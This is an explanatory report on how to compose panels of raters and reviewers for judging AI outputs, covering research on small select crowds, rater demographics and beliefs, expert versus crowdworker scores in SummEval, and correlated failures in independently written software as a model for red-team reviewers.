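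The case for mixed panels is stronger for finding flaws that anyone can confirm than for scoring answers whose quality is in dispute. When one red-teamer finds a prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions, the others can confirm this by running it. But when one reviewer thinks a fluent answer is wrong and eight disagree, the panel may outvote the person who is right.

### Small groups with good track records

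Companies can also combine selection with averaging by ranking people on past accuracy and averaging the top few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, tested this on two collections of data. One contained 31,700 estimates of things such as temperatures, distances and prices from laboratory studies. The other contained about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators made between 1969 and 2009. The researchers divided each method's error by the error of a typical member of the group, so lower numbers are better:

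| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person on the previous question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person on the record so far | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average of a few people, chosen on the previous question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average of a few people, chosen on the record so far | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Following the best individual was the worst approach in both collections. Small groups of two to ten people did about as well as the whole crowd or slightly better. *The wisdom of select crowds*, a larger version of the study published by the same researchers in 2014, covered 90 data sets and recommended averaging the judgments of the top five people.

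The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 economists in the second half of 2005, but his forecasts of economic growth and inflation for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd. Choosing a small group instead of one expert protects against this kind of bad luck, because the company has to identify only several of the better people, not the single best.

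People underestimate this benefit. Mannes and colleagues described a committee of five who forecast film attendance and were typically wrong by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. They asked 96 adults how wrong the average of the five forecasts would be, and 67 answered 30. Those 67 people had averaged the errors and overlooked that forecasts that are too high can cancel out ones that are too low.

In another experiment, students earned money by choosing which of 11 economists to rely on. When they had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11, they chose one economist 80 per cent of the time. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always using the full average. Managers with the same instinct might trust a single top evaluator too much.

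Other studies also favour selection. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* found that small groups of fantasy football players, identified in advance, beat the larger crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) advises managers to find and use small, select groups of forecasters. But the winning groups were chosen for their past accuracy. In the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Jack Soll, one of the researchers who recommended averaging the top five, describes the approach as one for people who have perhaps 30 to 100 opinions to choose from.

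Mannes and colleagues warn that people who lack such records often rely on poor signs of expertise, including confidence and talkativeness. Candidates display both in an interview. A company that picks its top five by interview gives up the variety of a large group without necessarily getting better judges.

### Choosing people for what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a better way to choose forecasters than ranking them by their own accuracy. They measured each person's contribution by comparing the accuracy of the crowd's average forecast with and without that person. By this measure, even someone with a good record contributes little if they are right only when everyone else is, while someone who is right when most of the crowd is wrong contributes a lot.

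They tested the method on volunteers' probability forecasts for 104 events in politics, business and other fields, using only the 420 volunteers who had forecast at least ten. They scored each method from 0 to 100 on events they had not used to choose or weight the forecasters. A forecaster who always answered 50 per cent would score 75.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighting all 420 people by their past scores | 77.4 |
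| Weighting the top 220 people by their past scores | 80.1 |
| Simple average of all 420 people | 83.7 |
| Simple average of the 220 people with positive contributions | 86.5 |
| Average of those 220 people, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |

Weighting volunteer forecasters by their past scores did worse than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters tend to succeed and fail together, so past scores don't separate them well. A new measure of how much each forecaster contributed did separate them, and forecasts based on it beat the simple average on 71 of 90 later events. Forecasters' education had little to do with how much they contributed.

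A second test used professional forecasts of European inflation. Of the 76 forecasters who had made at least ten predictions, 15 scored worse on average than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Yet these 15 improved the crowd's forecast more often than not, because each seemed to know something useful during certain periods. A company that ranked evaluators by average accuracy would have rejected all of them.

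The crowd did best when Budescu and Chen averaged only the six people who contributed most. They found that number by looking at the results, so it may make the method look better than it is. However many people they selected, the same survey's forecasts of economic growth remained worse than giving every outcome the same probability. Choosing among a panel's members won't supply relevant knowledge that none of them has.

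Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, compared ways of choosing small groups from American and European economic forecasters in 30 trials. Ranking people by their accuracy over the previous year reduced the squared error to an average of 84 per cent of the whole crowd's. Their own method started with everyone and repeatedly removed the person whose departure helped most. It reduced the squared error to 74 per cent and typically kept about ten people, while ranking kept two or three.

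The comparison is limited because all 30 trials came from the same two surveys, and Olsson and Loveday did not test the rule of taking the top five. Still, their results, like Budescu and Chen's, suggest that a company should judge a candidate partly by what the rest of the panel already knows.

Not every study finds that independence helps. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed expert panels whose estimates could be compared with the true values. When experts' best guesses were more closely related, the panels were worse at stating how uncertain they were but had smaller percentage errors. Cooke also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

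### Ordinary people and professional fact-checkers

Economists are all experts, so their forecasts can't show whether a varied group of amateurs can match a few professionals. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked out for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. In addition, 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half of them also saw which website had published each article.

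The researchers then averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers from each side of politics. The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. Among people who saw the publisher, the average rating of eight laypeople correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and that of 22 laypeople correlated at 0.66. When shown two articles, only one of which most fact-checkers had rated true, a group of 26 rated that one higher 86 per cent of the time.

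The 22 amateurs' higher figure is not quite comparable with the professional's, because the amateurs were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than the rating of one. The ratings of a fourth, equally good fact-checker would have an expected correlation of about 0.72 with that average. The amateurs came close to this without doing any research, which is still impressive. Asking 22 people to read a headline would probably also be much cheaper than paying someone to investigate the article.

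The study also offers some support for selecting raters. People who knew more about politics or did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test agreed more with the fact-checkers. That makes them better individual raters by this standard, but a panel made up entirely of such people might not gain as much, since they could also share more errors.

People who preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers too. They may have been more accurate, or they may have shared the fact-checkers' political leanings, and comparing their ratings with the fact-checkers' can't show which. Either way, a company that selected raters for agreement with fact-checkers would probably end up with more Democrats. The company could prevent this by deliberately balancing the panel by party.

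### When two different groups miss in the same direction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, chosen for their track records. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report, says the tournament rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had a reason to argue well.

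By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
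| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI. The experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. Weighting the groups equally would have produced about 17 per cent, which is better than the superforecasters alone but worse than the experts alone. Mixing helps most when the groups err in opposite directions. Here both erred in the same direction, so averaging their figures could not produce one closer to the truth than the experts' own.

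Both groups were also wrong about climate technology, but there they were too optimistic. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. So the participants weren't simply cautious about all new technology.

These results don't prove that the groups had the same blind spot before the tournament, because they discussed the questions with each other, which may have brought their views closer together. Rapid AI progress in general would also push up the results on all four AI questions at once, so the groups' errors on them are better evidence of one large shared surprise than of four separate mistakes.

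Selection did improve the forecasts overall. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But there was no evidence that even the median beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

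The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked another set of forecasts about AI tests from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters were still predicting too little progress. An organisation that kept giving the two groups equal weight would have lost some of the benefit of the machine learning researchers' improvement.

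## What do rater studies show about education and background?

Raters' education and background make small differences, on average, to how they rate the same items, and are weak predictors of how any one person will rate. Raters' beliefs about the subject usually matter more. In these studies, the two panels that differed most were experts and crowdworkers rating summaries of news articles, but the experts also worked under different rules.

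In most of the studies, people rated how offensive, toxic or polite a text was. These ratings have no agreed right answer, so the studies show how opinions vary with background, but mostly can't show whether people from different backgrounds make different mistakes.

### How much background explains

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, treat each judgment as the sum of three parts:

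judgment = baseline + group deviation + individual deviation

The baseline is how a broad range of people would judge the item on average. The group deviation is how far people with the rater's background tend to differ from that average, and the individual deviation is the rest of the difference between the rater's own judgment and the baseline.

They examined three collections of ratings. DICES covers the safety of conversations with AI, D3CODE covers online comments rated by people in many countries, and POPQUORN includes Reddit comments rated by Americans. For each collection, they worked out how much of the disagreement about the same item any one characteristic could explain:

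| Ratings | Characteristics | Most that any one explained |
|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Region, country, age, gender, socio-economic status | 6.2% |
| POPQUORN | Gender, race, age, education | 2.6% |
| DICES | Gender, race, age, education | 1.7% |

DICES comes closest to the work of AI evaluators, and education explained at most 1.7 per cent of the disagreement among its raters. Wang and colleagues also found that pairs of raters agreed between 63 and 71 per cent of the time overall, and that sharing a characteristic, such as having a degree, raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points.

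### Education and occupation

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, created POPQUORN with 1,484 people who matched the American population by sex, age and race. For three of its tasks, they compared people who had degrees with people who had only finished high school, allowing for age, gender and race:

| Task | People | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
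| Rate how offensive a comment is, from 1 to 5 | 262 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Rate how polite an email is, from 1 to 5 | 506 | 0.15 lower | 0.14 lower |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage, scored from 0 to 1 | 459 | No clear difference | 0.06 higher |

The reading task is the most useful here because it had an answer key. People highlighted the words that answered a question and were scored on how closely their highlights matched the key. Those with a graduate degree did a little better. Age made more difference, with people in their early fifties scoring 0.12 higher than the youngest group. A company that hired only people with graduate degrees might therefore get slightly more accurate readers, but it could do as well by hiring older people.

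The comparison covers how many marks people lost, not whether people with the same education lost them on the same questions. Each question went to four or five people, so someone could check this using the published answers.

Pei and Jurgens checked 50 answers that had not earned full marks and found eight cases in which the crowd was right and the answer key was wrong. A company that used the key to screen applicants would have marked down people who gave those correct answers.

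The effect of education on politeness ratings is less certain than it looks. Each person rated about 50 emails, so one strict person contributed about 50 low ratings. If these are counted as 50 separate pieces of evidence, and the strict person happens to have a degree, that person's strictness can look like an effect of education.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, avoided this problem by using a statistical model that accounts for how strict each rater is. When they reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings this way, no rater characteristic, including education and occupation, had a clear effect on its own. The differences by race and age that Pei and Jurgens had reported disappeared. Maurer and colleagues did not reanalyse the politeness ratings, which could have the same problem.

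The study's method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero, and 262 people is a small sample for detecting an effect of occupation. Education or occupation could therefore still have small effects, but the result gives a company no reason to expect large ones.

The same study offers weak evidence that background affects which cues people use. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another set of hate speech ratings, by 1,385 people, the effect of hedging words depended on the rater's education. If people with different education respond to different cues, a mixed panel might make more varied mistakes. But Maurer and colleagues searched as many as 5,264 possible effects to find such patterns, and they traced one pattern, involving Hindu raters, to a coincidence in which raters had received which comments.

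### Beliefs and identity

Raters' beliefs can affect their ratings much more than their education does. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 social media posts. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The raters also answered questions about their politics, views on free speech and attitudes to race.

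People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the five prejudiced posts less offensive (correlation −0.51), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.37). People who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to find the posts more offensive (0.45). Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated it at 3.59.

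If ratings and beliefs follow bell curves, these figures mean that, of two participants, the one with stronger racist beliefs will find the posts less offensive about 67 per cent of the time. A Black participant will find them more offensive than a white participant about 58 per cent of the time. At least on this subject, people's beliefs therefore predict their ratings better than their race does.

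One of the scales measured the belief that there is a correct way to use English. People who scored higher on it tended to find the prejudiced posts less offensive, but the correlation was weak (−0.15). A writing test might favour people with this belief, although caring about correct English is different from writing well.

Sap and colleagues ran a second study that was more like ordinary rating work, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give prejudiced posts lower ratings. Ratings of those posts had significant or nearly significant links only with raters' attitudes to racism, hate speech and free speech, not with their race, gender or politics.

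Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested identity more directly by recruiting three pools of raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who belonged to neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments on news articles.

The pools hardly differed in how much toxicity they saw overall. The third pool's odds of rating a comment more toxic were about 4 per cent lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. The biggest gap was for threats, where the third pool's odds were 29 per cent lower than the African American pool's. For insults, the third pool's odds were higher than the African American pool's.

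Pools of raters can have similar totals and still disagree about particular comments. The average toxicity rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about one comment in eight. The disagreements went in both directions, so they nearly cancelled out in the totals. Of the comments with large disagreements, 71 per cent mentioned one of the two identity groups, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched.

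Some of this is chance, since averages of five ratings would differ by a point on some comments even if all the raters came from the same pool. But chance doesn't obviously explain why the disagreements were concentrated on comments about identity, unless those comments were harder to judge.

The raters had also passed a 50-question test with a score of at least 75 per cent, and the recruiter chose the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous questions about the two groups out of the test so that it would not teach raters the "right" view of them. The test could still have made the pools more alike by removing people with unusual ideas of toxicity.

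### Real group differences, poor individual predictions

A difference between two groups' averages can be real even if the groups overlap so much that membership says little about a person. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much of the variation in ratings depended on who the raters were, using all their recorded characteristics together. They compared ten sets of ratings with answers to a survey about voting. These are some of the results:

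| What people judged or chose | Explained by who they were |
|---|---|
| Whether an action is socially acceptable (volunteers from 87 countries) | 0.5% |
| How polite an email is | 1.4% |
| How offensive a Reddit comment is | 2.9% |
| How toxic a social media comment is (including raters' attitudes and habits) | 10.6% |
| How they voted in the 2012 US presidential election | 71.9% |

The method can detect large effects, since it found one for voting. Most ratings depend less on background than American votes do. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarisation has made votes predictable, while judging a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation.

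The percentages slightly understate the effect on disagreement, because they are measured against variation between texts as well as between raters. Excluding the variation between texts would raise the 10.6 per cent to about 14 per cent. Hu and Collier's model also does not include combinations of characteristics, such as being both old and conservative. Maurer and colleagues found that such combinations sometimes mattered when neither characteristic did alone.

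Treating a group's average as a description of each member is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group membership still helps when an AI model predicts each person's ratings individually. The researchers trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 people would rate comments for toxicity. They then added a component for each group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared the result with a version that assigned people to groups at random. The real groups did not significantly improve the predictions, and the random groups often did slightly better.

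That model had already learned from each person's own ratings, which may have left little to gain from knowing the person's group. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, therefore also tested predictions for people whose ratings the model had never seen. They used five tasks, including one in which 104 people rated the safety of 350 DICES conversations. Knowing a new rater's age, gender, race and education barely improved predictions compared with using the text alone.

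The same information had seemed helpful for raters who were already in the model's training data. The improvement came mainly from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, which let the model identify them individually. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her sixties with a doctorate, for example, the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Asian women, older people or people with doctorates.

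A company still needs to consider the make-up of a large panel. Averaging reduces individual deviations, but if every rater comes from the same group, it doesn't reduce the deviation they share. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that demographic information improved AI predictions of a large group's average more than it improved predictions of single ratings.

Suppose a panel's members all come from one group, and their individual deviations are independent. Its average will differ from the average of the whole population, partly because of individual quirks and partly because of the group. The table gives the group's share of the expected squared difference, using the highest figures for DICES and D3CODE:

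| Members | If the characteristic explains 1.7% of disagreement | If it explains 6.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 9 | 13% | 37% |
| 30 | 34% | 66% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |

The difference gets smaller as the panel grows, but the part due to the group doesn't. Drawing everyone from one group would limit the panel to the equivalent of about 16 independent people in the 6.2 per cent case and 59 in the 1.7 per cent case. Both limits are mild compared with the limit of about three when errors have a correlation of 0.3. They also concern how well the panel represents the population's opinion, which may itself be wrong.

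Group averages can also mislead if the groups are different sizes. In POPQUORN, the average rating from white participants correlated at 0.66 with earlier ratings of the same comments, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens inferred that white people had probably supplied most of the earlier ratings.

But each comment had about nine raters, who matched the population, so a typical comment would have had about six white raters and one Black rater. A single rating is noisier than an average of six. A rough calculation from the overall agreement among POPQUORN's raters gives an expected correlation of about 0.41 for one rater and 0.64 for six, even if race made no difference. The difference in group size could therefore account for nearly all of the gap.

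### Two panels and 1,600 summaries

Experts and crowdworkers can differ far more than demographic groups do. In *SummEval* (2020), 16 AI systems each summarized 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowdworkers' was close to zero.

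Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used these ratings to find out what happens when a company checks an AI judge against one panel or the other. The AI judge was a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored the same summaries. The table shows the correlations:

| Quality | Experts and crowd | AI judge and experts | AI judge and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
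|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A company that had hired the experts would think the AI judge was fairly good, while one that had hired the crowdworkers would think it was useless. A better AI judge would still have seemed useless to the second company. Narayanan tried six versions of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

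Random error doesn't explain the gap between the panels either. Each panel was consistent enough that their average coherence scores should have correlated at about 0.81 if both were measuring the same thing, but the actual correlation was 0.04. The crowdworkers had also passed a screening, were native English speakers and earned an average of $12 an hour, so they weren't just clicking at random.

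The two panels seem to have responded to different things. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1 per cent in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. Differences between the original articles explained more of the variation in the crowd's scores, at 11 to 16 per cent, compared with 6 per cent expected by chance. The crowdworkers tended to give similar scores to all 16 summaries of an article, which could mean that the article's subject influenced them more than the summaries' quality.

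*SummEval* attributed some of the crowd's behaviour to a halo effect, since crowdworkers gave a summary similar scores on all four qualities. Narayanan confirmed that crowdworkers did this more than experts. But if they had just been scoring overall quality four times, their overall scores should have matched the experts', and the correlation between the two was only 0.07. Summary length explained little of the crowd's scores either.

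*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the expert and crowd panels using a stricter measure of agreement than correlation. The measure is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and it falls when the panels use different parts of the scale. It was 0.02 for coherence and 0.06 for relevance, but −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. The experts gave most summaries high marks for consistency, so a crowd that used lower marks could fall below zero even without ranking the summaries in the opposite order.

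#### Why expertise may not be the cause

The experts and crowdworkers received the same instructions but followed different procedures. The crowdworkers rated each summary once, without seeing anyone else's scores. The experts did a second round in which they could see each other's first scores. Agreement among the experts was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second.

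The experts became the more consistent panel only after seeing each other's scores. They may have used the second round to correct careless mistakes, or some may have given way to colleagues who were wrong. Either would raise agreement, so the rise alone can't distinguish between them.

Expertise probably had some effect, since a second round alone seems unlikely to have produced two panels with almost nothing in common. But Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work, because the experts and crowdworkers also followed different procedures. To separate the effect of expertise from that of procedure, researchers would have to put both groups through both procedures.

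The comparison also doesn't prove that the experts were right. The AI judge agreed with them, but it could have relied on the same cues. But the crowd's scores were clearly no use for deciding which system wrote the best summaries, because they barely differed from one system to the next.

Combining experts and crowdworkers with different errors helps only when both groups measure the right thing. Suppose their scores are unrelated, and the experts' average has a validity of 0.8 while the crowd's has none. Giving the two averages equal weight would reduce the validity to 0.57, but a company that considered only how little the groups agree would see them as ideal partners. The crowds who rated news headlines do seem to have measured the right thing, since their ratings came close to those of professional fact-checkers.

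Few companies or researchers could find such a problem in existing data. Narayanan examined 13 collections used for checking AI judges, and only *SummEval* allowed this comparison item by item. Others had only one kind of rater or had merged everyone's scores. Both of *SummEval*'s panels would also have passed an ordinary check of agreement among their members.

### Translation and emotional support

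Researchers had already found a similar gap in translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess the best systems from a 2020 translation competition in two language pairs. The professionals ranked the systems very differently than the competition's crowdworkers had, and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic measures outperformed the crowdworkers, just as Narayanan's AI judge matched the experts more closely than the crowd did.

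Here too, the procedures differed. The professionals identified specific errors and could see the whole document, while the crowdworkers gave scores. Seeing the whole document lets a translator notice errors that can't be found in a single sentence, such as a name that changes halfway through. The competition also collected only about one or two crowd ratings per passage, so the crowd's scores were noisier than *SummEval*'s. These differences make it hard to tell how much of the professionals' advantage came from their training.

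Experts also judge emotional support differently from other people. In *SummEval*, crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, but in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which covered emotional support from AI, laypeople hardly did. Agreement between laypeople was 0.08 to 0.27 on three aspects of a response, such as whether it soothed the user, while agreement between two experts was 0.40 to 0.80. Averaging many laypeople's ratings might help here, because much of their disagreement could be noise.

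Adding more lay raters would not correct an error that most laypeople share. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The researchers suggest that laypeople may give a speaker credit for good intentions, while experts apply formal theories of empathic communication to the words. If the experts are right, adding more crowdworkers would only make the overestimate more precise. That is not obvious, though, because a person who feels comforted by a kind but clumsy message has not misjudged their own feelings.

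### Can a mix of backgrounds supply a mix of errors?

Varying the backgrounds of a panel can reduce errors that come from one group's outlook, but not errors in the baseline that people of every background share. If a fluent but wrong medical answer convinces people regardless of education, gender or age, a panel balanced on all three will approve it. Ratings of offensiveness can't show how common these shared errors are, because no one knows what the baseline should be.

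Some group differences also have little to do with noticing different flaws. Narayanan reports that demographic groups in DICES differed in how unsafe a conversation had to be before they flagged it, not in which conversations they found most unsafe. Suppose one group flags the worst 10 conversations out of 100 and a stricter group flags the worst 20, including the same 10. Adding the stricter group would make the panel more cautious, but the company could do the same by telling the first group to be stricter. If both groups overlooked a certain kind of harm, neither change would reveal it.

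Matching a panel's demographics also doesn't reliably reproduce its opinions. Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's 4,309 raters into two equal groups with similar backgrounds and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both groups. A company that replaced a panel with another of the same demographic makeup might therefore see quite different patterns of judgment.

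Background is most likely to help when it gives people knowledge about the item they are rating. For example, someone may recognise a coded insult because others have used it against them. Goyal and colleagues' results fit this, since their rater pools disagreed most often about comments that mentioned the groups. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the study of primates. Researchers had explained social hierarchies mainly by the behaviour of males and overlooked the active role of females, until more women entered the field and corrected this factual error.

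This is a good argument for including people with relevant experience, but it is little help in choosing people for unrelated tasks. The women who joined primatology were also trained primatologists. There is no similar reason to expect a mix of men and women to catch more mistakes in a chatbot's tax advice, although people who have filled in the relevant tax form might catch more.

### Disagreements with no error to correct

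Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. If graduates find an email less polite than other people do, Pei and Jurgens regard both views as valid. An AI that learned mainly from graduates, as InstructGPT seems to have done, might write more formally than many users would like, even if every rater reported their own reaction accurately. Fixing this would mean changing whose reactions count rather than finding better judges of politeness.

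Toxicity is harder to classify because rating it can combine a value judgement with a prediction. Goyal and colleagues told raters that a toxic comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as rude, but whether readers would leave is a question of fact, and members of the group a comment attacks may be better able to judge it. Researchers could check these predictions against readers' behaviour, but they can't tell from ratings alone whose prediction was right.

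González Barman and colleagues argue that using a variety of raters has ethical and factual benefits. It exposes an AI to values that a narrow group would leave out, and comparing different points of view can reveal assumptions that no one within a single group would question. They add that individual raters need not be balanced, because combining people who each hold a clear position can produce a balanced result. This is a reason not to screen out everyone with strong opinions, provided the company recruits people on more than one side.

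The two benefits call for different treatment of a lone dissenter. If one rater in nine objects that a chatbot has misquoted a law, the company should look up the law, and if the objection is correct, it should outweigh the eight approvals. If one in nine objects that the chatbot's joke is disrespectful to religious people, there may be nothing to look up. The company has to decide how much weight to give people who would be offended, and it can do that only if it keeps the individual ratings and knows something about who gave them. Removing the dissenter for disagreeing would change whose values the AI learns without making the panel more accurate.

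## Do similar reviewers overlook the same failures?

Similar reviewers probably overlook many of the same failures, but no one seems to have measured how often among red-teamers or safety reviewers. The best evidence comes from software engineering, where programmers who worked separately on the same task wrote programs that failed together far more often than they would have by chance. AI researchers have mostly studied who takes part in red-teaming and what they look for, while critics of safety review have focused on who funds and employs the reviewers.

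Red-teaming and safety review are searches for flaws, so only one person needs to find each flaw. If the company can confirm the flaws people report and is willing to act on them, a flaw gets through only when everyone misses it.

### The chance that everyone misses

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how often separately written programs fail together, and the same mathematics applies to reviewers. They were interested in systems such as flight control, where a software failure can kill people. Engineers hoped to make these systems safer by running several programs from different teams, so that if one failed, the others could make up for it.

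For any flaw, let *m* be the proportion of potential reviewers who would miss it. If a company picks two reviewers at random and they work separately, the chance that both miss the flaw is *m* × *m*. Averaging this over all the flaws gives:

chance that both miss = (average m)² + variance of m

Assuming that reviewers miss flaws independently gives only the first term. The second term is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

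Suppose nine reviewers each miss 30 per cent of a chatbot's flaws. If every flaw is equally hard to find, all nine will miss only about 0.002 per cent of them (0.3⁹), or one in 50,000. Now suppose that a fifth of the flaws are much harder, perhaps because they are in fluent answers that cite sources. Each reviewer misses 95 per cent of the hard flaws and 13.75 per cent of the rest, which is still 30 per cent overall. But all nine now miss 12.6 per cent:

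0.2 × 0.95⁹ + 0.8 × 0.1375⁹ ≈ 0.126

| Reviewers | Flaws that all miss, if equally hard | Flaws that all miss, if a fifth are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17.4% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 12.6% |

After three reviewers, nearly all the remaining flaws are hard ones, and each new reviewer finds only one in twenty of those. The company can't tell from its reviewers' individual records which column describes them, because each reviewer misses 30 per cent of the flaws in both.

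Even very good reviewers may not be independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. Two of these programs would still fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An engineer would need 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough with independent failures, to get the chance of a wrong majority vote below one in a billion.

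A selection filter can make this worse because *m* depends on who the potential reviewers are. A flaw that 95 per cent of graduates would miss might be obvious to half the people who had claimed the benefit a chatbot was describing. If the company hires only graduates, the flaw is hard for its panel to spot, even though it wouldn't be for a broader group.

Training can also improve individual reviewers without improving the panel. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs' remaining failures more alike. Suppose the nine reviewers take a course that cuts their misses on ordinary flaws from 13.75 to 5 per cent but doesn't help with the hard ones. Each reviewer now misses 23 per cent of all flaws instead of 30, but 12.6 per cent are still missed by all nine.

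### Twenty-seven programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in 1986 that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence system, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Most programs were very reliable. But 1,255 of the tests caused more than one program to fail, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently.

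Some of the shared failures involved programs from both universities, even though the programmers had worked separately. The programmers gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that people fail together because they find the same things difficult, even if they never speak to each other.

The result was controversial because supporters of the method had expected separate teams to make few mistakes in common. Algirdas Avižienis, one of the method's pioneers, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed a rigorous enough development process. Knight and Leveson stood by the result in a reply to their critics. They had concluded that engineers could not assume independence when calculating the benefit of using several programs, not that using several was useless. Nearly two decades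 later, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described the correlation between faults as a matter of debate.

The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that failures are independent, but weaker evidence against choosing reviewers of one type. The programmers were all students with training in the same discipline, and Knight and Leveson did not compare them with a more varied group. Some parts of the task may have been tricky for anyone, in which case hiring people with different backgrounds would not have prevented the shared failures.

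### Reviewers who work differently

A company may get further by having reviewers use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop in deliberately different ways. If one reviewer uses method A and another uses method B, the formula becomes:

chance that both miss = average m for A × average m for B + covariance

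The covariance measures whether flaws that are hard to find with one method are also hard to find with the other. If they tend to be easy to find with the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair will do better than two independent reviewers.

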